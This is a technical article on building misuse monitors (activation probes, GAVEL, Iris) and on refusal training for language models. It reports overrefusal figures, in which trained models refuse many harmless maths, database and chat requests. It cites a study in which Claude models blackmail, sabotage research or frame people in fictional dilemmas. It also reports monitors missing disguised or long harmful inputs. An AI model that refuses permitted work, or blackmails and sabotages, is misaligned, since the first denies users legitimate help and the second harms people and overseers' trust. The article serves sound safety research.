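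Real activations have thousands of dimensions and are much less tidy, but Schwarz's probes behaved the same way. Training them on matched pairs largely fixed the problem. If the model refuses all the harmful examples, a probe can also learn to detect the model's tendency to refuse. The harmless examples therefore need as much care as the harmful ones, as they do with text classifiers.

### GAVEL: misuse types built from 23 elements

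In January 2026, Rozenfeld and colleagues proposed a different way to make a monitor more precise. Their system, GAVEL, detects 23 small elements of what a model is doing and uses rules to combine them into types of misuse, such as phishing or romance scams, instead of using a separate probe for each type.

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the user | Buy, click or enter, download or install, go somewhere, grant or approve, provide or give, send or transfer |
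| Tasks | Create content, build trust, write database queries |
| Behaviour | Engage emotionally, threaten, spread hate speech, pose as a human, agree uncritically, endorse conspiracies |
| Topics | Taxation, incorrect database syntax, electoral politics, personal information, payment tools, LGBTQ+, ethnic or racial identity |

For each element, the researchers used 300 short texts that illustrate it, such as threatening sentences for "threaten". They asked the language model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations as it wrote. Training on these activations gave a more accurate detector than training on activations from running the texts through the model. The detector is a small neural network that reads five tokens at a time and gives each element its own probability. It can recognise several elements at once, even though each training text illustrates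 only one.

The rules use AND and OR. The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into giving away information or access, is:

**create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)**

In an invented conversation, a user asks for an email that appears to come from a bank. In the experiments, an element usually counts as present once it has appeared anywhere in the conversation.

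| What the model has written so far | Elements present | Phishing rule |
|---|---|---|
| A subject line and greeting | Create content | 1 AND (0 OR 0 OR 0) = 0 |
| A warning that the account will be closed | Create content, threaten | 1 AND (0 OR 0 OR 0) = 0 |
| An instruction to follow a link | Create content, threaten, click or enter | 1 AND (1 OR 0 OR 0) = 1 |

The rule fires at the third step, before the email has asked for any account details. The threat has no effect on the result because the phishing rule doesn't include it. An operator reviewing the alert can see which elements triggered the rule and at which tokens. This is harder to learn from a single harm score.

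GAVEL can also score a rule instead of returning a yes or no. For elements joined by AND, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities. If "create content" has a probability of 0.9 and "click or enter" 0.8, the score is 0.85. If the second probability drops to 0.05, the score falls to 0.21, so strong evidence for one element can't make up for the absence of another.

The phishing rule would also match a library newsletter that tells members to click a link to renew their cards, because writing one involves both creating content and telling people to click. Nothing in the rule represents deception or impersonation, which is what makes phishing harmful.

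### How GAVEL compares with a probe for misuse types

The researchers tested nine types of misuse: phishing, attacks on databases, reinforcing delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, election propaganda, racism, and tax, romance and shopping scams. For each type, GPT-4.1 generated 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on related subjects, and GPT-5 checked them. The researchers set aside 50 of the harmful conversations of each type to choose thresholds.

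The table compares GAVEL with a classifier that used the same kind of activations but learned the nine misuse types directly. Both methods monitored Mistral-7B. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful conversations caught and the share of harmless ones let through.

| Result | Classifier for misuse types | GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average balanced accuracy | 0.92 | 0.96 |
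| Average false positive rate, related conversations | 7% | About 0% |
| False positive rate, phishing | 35% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy, election propaganda | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Balanced accuracy, database attacks | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Balanced accuracy, tax scams | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate, UltraChat conversations | 3% | 8.8% |

GAVEL did better on average, but more than half of the other classifier's false positives came from phishing. Without phishing, that classifier's average false positive rate would be 3.5%. It also beat GAVEL on database attacks and tax scams.

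The comparison is weak evidence that smaller categories work better, because the classifier for misuse types trained only on harmful conversations, 1,000 for each type. GAVEL didn't train on harmless conversations either, but its human-written rules supplied some of the knowledge those conversations would have provided. The two systems also used activations collected in different ways. A fairer test would add matched harmless examples to the misuse classifier's training data and check whether GAVEL still did better.

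GAVEL flagged 8.8% of the ordinary chatbot conversations in UltraChat, almost three times as many as the classifier it beat on related conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and GAVEL caught every one, this rate would produce about 88 false alarms for each correct alert. GAVEL flagged only 0.8% of the dialogues between people in DialogSum.

The rules may explain the difference. Four of the nine require "create content", which chatbots do routinely, and elements add up over a conversation, so a long chat has many chances to complete a rule. This is a guess, because the researchers don't report which rules fired on UltraChat. GAVEL's false positive rates also vary between the paper's tables (0%, 4% and 14% for shopping scams), so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

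### A rule can be as broad as a topic

The election rule shows that small elements don't guarantee a narrow category:

**create content AND electoral politics**

The researchers wanted to catch propaganda, but this rule covers any political writing, including a teacher's worksheet on how voting works. It is about as broad as the ban on campaign content that Anthropic dropped in 2025. GAVEL wrongly flagged only 2% of the related harmless conversations in this category, but that may be because few of them asked the model to write anything.

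The rule for racism is better designed because it includes an element for harmful behaviour. It requires "create content", "ethnic or racial identity" and either "threaten" or "spread hate speech", so a history essay about an ethnic group shouldn't trigger it. The election rule would need a similar element, such as one for deception.

Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend starting with a concrete misuse, such as automating a financial scam over the phone, rather than an umbrella category like "all phone scams". The operator then defines a few elements that capture the misuse and writes a rule to combine them. They warn that if elements are too narrow, such as one for every variant of hate speech, the rules become unmanageable, and if they are too broad, the false positives return. This advice is sensible, but before using a rule, the operator should also try to think of ordinary requests that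 satisfy it, as the newsletter and the worksheet do here.

### Other languages and disguised requests

GAVEL's elements worked well across languages. The researchers wrote the training texts in English, then tested four misuse types in Spanish and Mandarin.

| Language | Harmful conversations caught, by type | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 86% to 100% | 1% |
| Spanish | 95% to 97% | 2% |
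| Mandarin | 86% to 98% | 1% |

GAVEL caught more tax scams in Spanish and Mandarin than in English. By contrast, the early version of HaloGuard, a text classifier, learned to treat Chinese script as a sign of danger. An activation monitor may avoid such mistakes if the language model it reads represents an idea similarly in different languages. But Spanish and Mandarin are both widely used, so these results don't show that GAVEL would work in languages the model handles poorly.

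GAVEL also handled disguised conversations better than GPT-4, which read only the text. On plain conversations, the two performed about equally well. On one set of disguised ones, GPT-4 caught between 0% and 55% of each misuse type, while GAVEL caught at least 86%. On another set, GPT-4 caught 91% of tax scams and GAVEL caught 71%. None of the disguises was designed to avoid GAVEL's elements, and the researchers leave such attacks to future work.

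### How much text each label covers

A developer can label a whole conversation, one exchange, a short passage or a single token. Labels for whole conversations take the least work to produce, but they cause problems for a probe that must give a score while the model is still writing.

Cunningham and colleagues faced this problem with the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which learned from labels on whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry lesson, and only one goes on to discuss a weapon. The lesson is then labelled "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training would push the probe towards giving it a 0.5 probability of being harmful.

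The researchers changed the training in two ways. They averaged scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one alarming word couldn't decide the result, and they gave each position t in the text a different weight in the loss:

**weight_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_s/τ)**

Here z_t is the averaged score at position t, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ, which earlier stood for the alert threshold, now controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. If τ is 1 and three positions score −3, −3 and 2, the last one gets almost 99% of the weight. Training concentrates on the passage that looks harmful, so the probe can give the harmless opening a low score without much penalty. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight goes to whatever looks most suspicious, so the probe learns to avoid a false alarm there. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced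 it most.

Another solution is to label smaller pieces of text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors Reflection AI's language model Beam. Much of the probe's training data consists of long sessions in which an AI agent uses software tools, and one session may contain both ordinary programming and an attack.

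The developers began with lists of cybersecurity techniques and set a different boundary between harmless and harmful for each kind. Developing a patch always counts as harmless, stealing credentials always counts as harmful, and network scanning and penetration testing count as harmful only when the purpose is malicious. This resembles the tiers Anthropic uses for its Fable models. As in HaloGuard, the fine divisions help the developers cover the subject in the training data, while the finished probe gives a single harm score.

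The labelling works like this:

1. A language model divides each conversation into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation.
2. A language model answers a fixed graph of policy questions about each chunk, taking into account the conversation up to that point.
3. When an answer is uncertain, it moves on to more specific questions or follows both branches of the graph.
4. The chunk gets a label only if all the branches it could follow lead to the same verdict. Otherwise, the chunk stays in the conversation as context but doesn't count towards the loss.

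Leaving ambiguous chunks unlabelled keeps contradictory examples out of the training data, but only 99 of about 117,000 request and assistance chunks in the test conversations had no label. That seems very few for a subject with so much dual use, and the judge may often have been overconfident. When the researchers inspected chunks that the probe had flagged but the judge had labelled harmless, many appeared to contain harmful content.

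To test whether labeling each chunk helped, the researchers trained some probes on chunk labels and otherwise identical probes on one label per conversation. They measured AUROC over false positive rates from 0 to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 still means chance.

| What the probe had to identify | Trained on chunk labels | Trained on conversation labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.900 | 0.641 |
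| Harmful assistance from the model | 0.863 | 0.614 |
| Conversations containing any harm | 0.947 | 0.958 |

With two other training settings, chunk labels were again much better for locating harm, and conversation labels were again slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any. An operator who only reviews or closes whole accounts could save money by labelling whole conversations, but one who wants to interrupt a harmful answer and let the session continue needs chunk labels.

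### The Iris probe against a text monitor

The main result for Iris is that it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a text monitor using the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set. At those settings, the test results were:

| Result | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
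| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

Iris and Kimi K3 were almost equal at identifying harmful conversations. Iris was much better at finding the harmful parts, but it also flagged more harmless chunks, so its lead of 20 percentage points somewhat overstates its advantage. The looser setting doesn't explain the whole difference, because Iris also had a higher AUROC for chunks (0.884, compared with 0.781 for Kimi K3).

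Iris also learned from labels produced by the same judging process that labelled the test data, so it could learn the judge's tendencies, including its mistakes. Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. Part of Iris's lead may therefore come from agreeing with the judge rather than from recognising harm better.

Most of the harmless chunks that Iris flagged were close to harmful ones. Iris flagged 21% of harmless chunks in conversations that also contained harm, but 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless conversations. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source.

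The text monitors did better on isolated requests when false positives had to be rare. With thresholds chosen to flag at most 1% of harmless validation conversations, Iris caught 67.6% of harmful requests in a public test and flagged 2% of harmless ones. Kimi K3, a text monitor, caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. A service that answers single questions might reasonably prefer the text monitor.

The source of the training conversations also mattered. When Alfano and colleagues trained the probe only on conversations from their own automated testing, it scored 0.698 on conversations from real deployments and outside vendors. Training on about the same number of chunks from all these sources raised the score to 0.836. If a probe misses harmful requests, its operator should check whether the training data resembles real traffic before redrawing the categories.

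### The same category on longer and disguised inputs

Kramár and colleagues tested how well Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini performed on inputs unlike their training data. They studied one category, harmful cybersecurity requests, and varied how the probes combined evidence from different tokens. The training set had only 3,175 examples, nearly all short.

Their simplest probe averages the scores of all the tokens, which works badly on long inputs. For example, a harmful request with 100 tokens that each score 5 has an average of 5 on its own. If somebody puts it inside 900,000 tokens of harmless code that each score −1, the average falls to almost −1, and the probe misses the request.

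The probe selected for further tests averages only ten neighbouring tokens at a time, giving more weight to the most relevant ones, and uses the highest average as its score. It was also compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to classify the text.

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmful requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
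| Harmful requests in very long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harm that develops over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests disguised by an AI model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The selected probe used the same definition of harm and missed only 3% of the same requests, so the 99.1% miss rate doesn't show that the category was too narrow to recognise harmful requests in a new setting. A probe can also rely too heavily on the highest scores. One that used the highest-scoring individual tokens missed none of the harmful requests in very long inputs, but it flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

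The selected probe still missed more than 40% of the requests that an AI model had disguised. A better way of combining tokens didn't solve the problem of rewording. Using a language model as the classifier helped, but didn't solve it either.

The thresholds also affect how broad the category is in practice. When choosing them, Kramár and colleagues weighted a wrong flag on ordinary traffic at 50, a missed attack at 5, and a wrong flag on a harmless cybersecurity question at only 2. Those weights favour flagging some harmless cybersecurity questions to catch more attacks, because wrongly flagging a security student counts much less than wrongly flagging someone who asked about something else. An operator who mainly serves security professionals would need different weights, even with the same written category.

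### Using a probe to decide what needs a closer look

A probe can leave uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues gave a probe two thresholds. The probe lets through requests that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. The uncertainty in these results is large, so the saving is clearer than the improvement in accuracy.

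Anthropic researchers had reported in 2025 that a linear probe could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model and work well as a first check. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe uses one in this way. For exchanges that the probe passes on to the text classifier, the final score combines both:

**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

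During Anthropic's trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. Out of 100,000 exchanges, that is 5,500, of which the whole system flagged only 50, so more than 99% of the probe's alerts would have had no effect on users. A broad first check is therefore practical, even though the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. That would be a serious drawback if every alert led to a refusal.

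Two detectors are most useful together if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a small text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers and used less compute.

The first check can use a different category from the second. An operator could use "biology" to decide what to examine and something much narrower to decide what to block. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to look for harm, but they also describe a system at OpenAI whose first check only decides whether the content is about biology. A topic is easier to recognise than intent, and a check for biology is correct when it flags a harmless biology lesson. The first check has to err on the side of flagging, because content it misses never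 reaches the second.

### Why a new policy needs a new probe

Some text classifiers accept a changed definition as input, but a probe's policy exists only in its trained weights. Suppose an operator decides to allow searches for software vulnerabilities but still block code that exploits them. Raising the threshold would let through the blocked requests with the lowest scores, which may not be the ones the new policy allows. To apply the new policy, the operator has to relabel the examples and retrain the probe.

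Alfano and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Iris follows one cybersecurity policy and works with one language model, and they hope to develop probes that take instructions while running. Extending the method to biological weapons would require new training data, policies and tests. Training Iris is a fairly small job because it has only about 350,000 parameters, but its training set has more than a million labelled chunks. Changing the language model also requires retraining, because different models represent the same text with different activations, but the developer can reuse the labelled texts by running them through the new model.

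GAVEL avoids some of this work. An operator can change a rule without training anything, provided the elements it needs already exist. Rozenfeld and colleagues also tried a new type of misuse, in which a chatbot secretly promotes a medical service while pretending to give neutral advice. They wrote this rule:

**healthcare AND (being deceptive OR promoting) AND (build trust OR role playing)**

It caught 73% of such conversations with a false positive rate of 1%, while GPT-4 caught 24%. But only one of the rule's five elements, "build trust", was among the original 23, so the detector had to learn the other four before the rule could use them.

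Other ways of reading activations are more flexible. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) recommend "prompted probing", which combines a probe with an instruction written for the task. They found that it needed less training data and worked well on new kinds of input, but it takes more computing power for each request. *Activation Oracles* trains language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, so an operator could change the question instead of the probe. Running a second language model on all traffic would use up most of the computing power that probes save, so this method might work better as a second check.

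### General features that miss specific cases

Sparse autoencoders are one way to look for a ready-made "theft" detector inside the language model that an operator could use. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries, called features, in a large dictionary. Researchers name each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

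In a common version, the training loss for a list of activations x is:

**loss = |x − Σ f_i d_i|² + λ Σ f_i**

Each d_i is a unit-length direction in the dictionary, and f_i (zero or more) is how strongly that feature is active. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activity so that only a few features are active at once.

This training can divide a category in ways the operator didn't choose. With a larger dictionary, one general feature often becomes several specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. A single feature for theft might become separate ones for burglary, shoplifting and stolen data. An operator who labels one of these "theft" has a filter much narrower than its label.

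Feature absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) introduced the term in a study of features that seemed to recognise a word's first letter. A feature for words starting with S would be active on most of them but inactive on a few, because more specific features for those few words represented the first letter instead.

The loss makes this likely whenever one concept is a special case of another. Suppose the model represents theft with one direction and document theft with that direction plus a second one, at right angles to it and equally strong. The autoencoder could rebuild a request about document theft in two ways:

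- It could activate a "theft" feature and a "document" feature, each with a strength of 1. The activity penalty is 2λ.
- It could activate one "document theft" feature that points between the two directions, with a strength of √2. The activity penalty is about 1.41λ.

Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the one that uses fewer active features. The "theft" feature still activates on burglary and shoplifting but not on document theft, even though its name covers all three.

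An operator can't detect this by reading the texts that activate a feature, because all of them may be about theft while the missing cases are among the texts that don't activate it. The operator has to test the feature on examples from each known subcategory, including rare and very specific ones. A 2025 method called Matryoshka sparse autoencoders reduces absorption by training nested dictionaries of several sizes, so that the smaller ones have to keep the general features.

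A probe trained on labelled text can combine several features, so no single feature has to cover the whole category. Tillman and Mossing found that probes using sparse autoencoder features did better than probes on raw activations when computing power was limited. But classifiers using raw activations did better in practical cases discussed on the podcast Latent Space, including detecting harmful intent and personal data. The best choice seems to vary by task, so an operator should test both.

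Absorption comes from the autoencoder's dictionary, not from the language model. In the theft example, the general direction is still present in the raw activations for document theft, and a linear probe could learn to use it to catch all three kinds, depending on its training examples. Rozenfeld and colleagues chose labelled elements for GAVEL partly because a sparse autoencoder may never learn the concepts a safety policy needs.

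## Choosing categories in refusal training

Refusal training changes the model itself, so poorly chosen examples can affect its answers to requests unrelated to the category. To correct a model that refuses too much, the developer has to retrain it, unless they built in a control such as the refusal markers that Jain and colleagues proposed.

### How harmless wording becomes a reason to refuse

Xue and colleagues write the loss for refusal training as:

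**loss = α × (loss on harmful examples) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless examples)**

The weight α is between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more emphasis on refusing. The first term doesn't identify which part of a harmful request makes it harmful. Suppose one training example is a request for help making a testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Asking for help, making a video and endorsing a product are all harmless, but training links the whole request to a refusal. Each of these harmless parts can then become a refusal trigger, the researchers' term for a harmless cue that the model has learned to associate with refusing.

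The office worker's request about a filing cabinet consists of such triggers. To test how far the triggers' effect extends, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmless request of this kind three times, with each version less like the original than the one before. The least similar version of the cabinet request is only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 without safety training refused these requests before and after refusal training.

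| Harmless request | Before training | Harmful examples only (α = 1) | Most weight on harmless examples (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with the harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71% |
| Same details in new words | 3.2% | 100% | 71% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96% | 45% |

Rewording the same details made almost no difference, so the model hadn't simply memorised phrases. It refused less often when requests were further from the subject of the harmful examples. In a separate test on Llama 2, the activations for harmless requests that the model refused were closer to those for the triggers than were the activations for requests it answered.

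The last column is the most useful for a developer. The model still refused almost half of the least similar requests, even though the harmless examples had four times the weight of the harmful ones. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and few of them would have resembled the harmful requests.

### 248 matched examples against 22,000 general ones

To address this, the researchers use the triggers themselves as the harmless training examples and pair them with helpful answers, which applies the idea of matched pairs to refusal training. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, keeping the harmful examples the same.

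| Test of the Llama 3 model | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Harmless requests resembling harmful ones refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 85% | 0% | 2% |

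Matched examples almost eliminated refusals of maths problems, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Its refusal rate was higher than before training on every test of harmless requests, although the paper's text says overrefusal fell below its level before training.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the model refusing less of everything. When the researchers used less similar harmless examples, the model refused between 55% and 60% of general chat requests, up from 21%, and answered about 4% of SorryBench's harmful requests, down from 8%. A fair comparison would adjust each model until it answered the same share of harmful requests. Still, the drop in refused maths problems from 96% to 1% is very large compared with the loss of a few percentage points in safety.

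The trade-off was worse with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses instead of giving it responses to copy. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the model refused no maths problems, so the extreme result in the table seems to depend on the training method. The model still refused 67% of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Matched examples reduced this to 18%, but the model then answered 25% of SorryBench's harmful requests, up from 8%. That increase might be acceptable for minor property crime, but it would be too large for biological weapons.

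All these figures depend on a simple test that looks for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The test counts a useless answer without such a phrase as help, whether or not the request was harmful.

The harmful examples were the same throughout, so these large differences in overrefusal had nothing to do with how broad the harmful category was.

### One refusal marker or five

Jain and colleagues tested their refusal markers on CoCoNot, a collection that divides requests a model shouldn't simply answer into five categories:

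- Safety requests ask for harmful help.
- Humanising requests treat the model as a person, for example by asking for its personal opinion.
- Incomplete requests lack something the model needs.
- Indeterminate requests have no definite answer.
- Unsupported requests need abilities that the model doesn't have.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals. Some versions also trained on about 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble requests the model should refuse but are fine to answer. The test had 1,000 requests the model should refuse and 379 it should answer.

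| Training | Safety requests refused | Answerable requests refused | F1 (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, no marker | 99.2% | 31.8% | 0.900 |
| Refusals, one refusal marker | 99.5% | 32.9% | 0.914 |
| Refusals and contrast examples, no marker | 99.2% | 18.2% | 0.918 |
| Refusals and contrast examples, one refusal marker | 99.5% | 13.3% | 0.940 |
| Refusals and contrast examples, five refusal markers | 99.2% | 11.6% | 0.935 |

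Adding the contrast examples cut wrong refusals from 32% to 18% without a marker, and from 33% to 13% with one. The model refused just as many safety requests as before. Without a marker, however, it refused slightly fewer incomplete requests, 87% instead of 92%.

Replacing one refusal marker with five made little difference by itself. The model with five markers wrongly refused about 44 of the 379 answerable requests, compared with about 50 for the model with one. This fits the earlier argument that splitting a category helps mainly when the system treats the parts differently.

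Jain and colleagues then lowered the threshold to 0.1 for the two categories that their models tended to refuse least. For comparison, they also lowered the threshold to 0.1 for the model with one marker.

| Setting | Humanising requests refused | Indeterminate requests refused | Answerable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marker, no threshold | 87.8% | 85.8% | 13.3% |
| One marker, threshold 0.1 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 22.8% |
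| Five markers, no thresholds | 85.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| Five markers, threshold 0.1 for two categories | 90.1% | 93.6% | 11.9% |

Comparing the two models at a threshold of 0.1 overstates the advantage of the five markers, because the single marker's lower threshold applied to every category. A better comparison is with the single marker at its original threshold, since the two then wrongly refused similar shares of answerable requests. By that standard, the five markers gained 8 percentage points on indeterminate requests and 2 on humanising ones, and lost about 1 point or less in each of the other categories. The gain may be smaller on new requests, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same requests they tested on.

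Researchers disabled the five markers one at a time to test whether the categories were independent. Disabling a marker usually reduced refusals in its own category and had little effect on the others. Humanising requests were the exception, because many of them also fit another category. For example, a model might decline to recommend shares because it has no current prices, can't see the user's portfolio or shouldn't give financial advice. With the humanising marker disabled, the model could still refuse under another label. Developers should therefore check for overlapping categories before promising separate control over them.

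The markers also don't always match the responses that follow. In one test, 29 of the 1,048 responses that began with the refusal marker went on to answer, while 46 of the 323 that began with the "respond" marker were refusals. The refusal marker's probability was also a poor estimate of the actual refusal rate, with an average gap of 27 percentage points, or 23 after a simple correction. A developer who wants to set thresholds based on how serious each kind of error is would first have to measure how often the model actually refuses at each threshold.

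Only one of CoCoNot's five categories is about harm, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer could control refusals about fraud separately from refusals about weapons.

### A narrow category can still cause overrefusal

A second experiment by Jain and colleagues used a much narrower category, questions that a model can't answer because they are ambiguous about time or concern events after its training data ends. The researchers trained the model on up to 2,000 refusals of such questions, then tested it on ordinary trivia and on CoCoNot's other kinds of request.

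Without contrast examples, refusals of trivia questions rose from about 0% to about 15%. Refusals of the other CoCoNot requests rose from about 40% to about 50%, which is partly an improvement because the model was supposed to refuse those. Training on as few as 200 refusals increased both rates.

Adding one contrast example for each refusal prevented the increases. These examples were questions about dated events within the period the training data covered. They taught the model to distinguish questions about recent events from questions in general, so the developers didn't need harmless examples from every subject to keep it answering trivia.

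This is good evidence that training a model to refuse a narrow category can have broad effects. A model trained to refuse requests about one laboratory technique could also refuse ordinary chemistry questions. It is uncertain whether this happens as easily with harmful requests as with questions about recent events, but the results on refusal triggers suggest that it can.

### Do models have separate categories of refusal?

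If refusals on one subject spread to others, the model may use many of the same internal mechanisms for all of them. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for separate categories in the activations of three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared 11 types of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests and wrong refusals of harmless requests.

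For each type, they took at least 32 requests that should lead to a refusal and the same number of harmless ones. They calculated a direction for each type:

**r = average activations for requests to refuse − average activations for harmless requests**

They then compared the directions using cosine similarity:

**similarity = (r₁ · r₂) / (|r₁| × |r₂|)**

Two directions that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0. Directions for harmful or inappropriate requests were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete requests or requests beyond the model's abilities.

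Ten of the 11 directions were calculated by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of harmless requests, which makes them more similar. Suppose the averages for hate speech, crime and harmless requests all lie at a distance L from a common centre, in three directions at right angles to one another. The hate speech and crime averages then have nothing in common, but subtracting the harmless average from each gives two directions, r₁ and r₂, with a similarity of 0.5, because r₁ · r₂ is L² and each has a length of √2 × L. A typical similarity of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that two types of refusal share anything inside the model.

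Changing the activations is a better test. The researchers strengthened one direction at a time while the model responded to the same 200 requests, half of which it should have refused. At the reported strength, Gemma 2 refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should have refused and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used.

Directions are hard to tell apart when the model refuses almost everything, but correct and wrong refusals also rose together at the weaker settings the researchers tried. They rose slightly more slowly for the non-safety types. The results combine requests on many subjects, so they don't show whether strengthening the hate speech direction affects requests about hate speech more than other requests.

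The choice of direction mostly changed the content of the refusals. Strengthening the humanising direction produced refusals emphasising that the model isn't human, and the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Some safety directions produced moral judgements, and others produced warnings about illegality or harm.

Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features. They found a small core of features that many types of refusal share, and many others that appear in only one or a few types. Strengthening a few of the refusal features again increased both correct and wrong refusals, while strengthening randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

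#### How many dimensions does refusal need?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. They required the directions both to cause refusals of harmless requests and to prevent refusals that would otherwise occur. Adding directions should improve control only until there are enough of them.

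The researchers tested one, two, three and five directions on two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, but even five were not enough for what they call refusal in general contexts, where the model is instructed to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion.

The second result doesn't show that six or ten directions would work. In Llama, using more than three directions was little better at causing refusals than using three, and even five didn't reliably prevent refusals. In Qwen, using more directions made some responses incoherent. The researchers also found the directions for safety refusals by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, but found those for general refusals by comparing refusals with helpful responses, so some of the difference between the two sets may come from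 the method.

The result for safety refusals also comes from treating all harmful requests as one group. One direction can make a model more or less willing to refuse all of them, but the model may still represent fraud and weapons differently.

#### What this means for separate controls

Strengthening a "weapons refusal" direction probably won't make a model refuse more requests about weapons without also making it refuse more about household chemicals. The evidence suggests that the model would refuse more requests of every kind, and perhaps mention weapons more often in its refusals.

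It makes more sense to control how the system recognises a category than how strongly it refuses. Joad and colleagues cite research that separates a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal. Jain and colleagues' markers also work at the recognition stage, because the model chooses a category before it writes the response. Separate text classifiers or probes, each with its own threshold, would also recognise categories, without relying on the model to distinguish between types of refusal.

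These studies cover only small models. Larger ones may separate types of refusal more clearly, but a developer would need to test this before depending on it.

### Training on cases or on reasons

Refusal training usually shows a model what to do in particular cases. A developer could instead teach it why some requests or actions are harmful, hoping it will apply those reasons to cases the training didn't cover.

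*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, directly compared training on narrow cases with training on more general reasoning. Its tests placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The results are only indirect evidence about refusals, because the tests covered misconduct by the model itself rather than help with a user's harmful request.

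| Training data | Approximate size | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with explanations | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

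The second row is surprising because every example showed the model declining an opportunity very similar to those in the tests. Adding good reasons worked much better. With about 1/28 of the data, the advice examples achieved as much as the largest set of dilemmas, even though the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

The quality of the reasoning in the advice examples seems to have been essential to this success, which the different subject matter doesn't explain by itself. In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. When the researchers left out this step, the model's misconduct rate was 19%, not much better than without the training.

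Training on similar dilemmas also didn't reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Training on dilemmas similar to the test is risky for a developer because it can stop the misconduct the test would reveal without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas of this kind and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The two models differ in other ways too, so the training data may not be the only cause.

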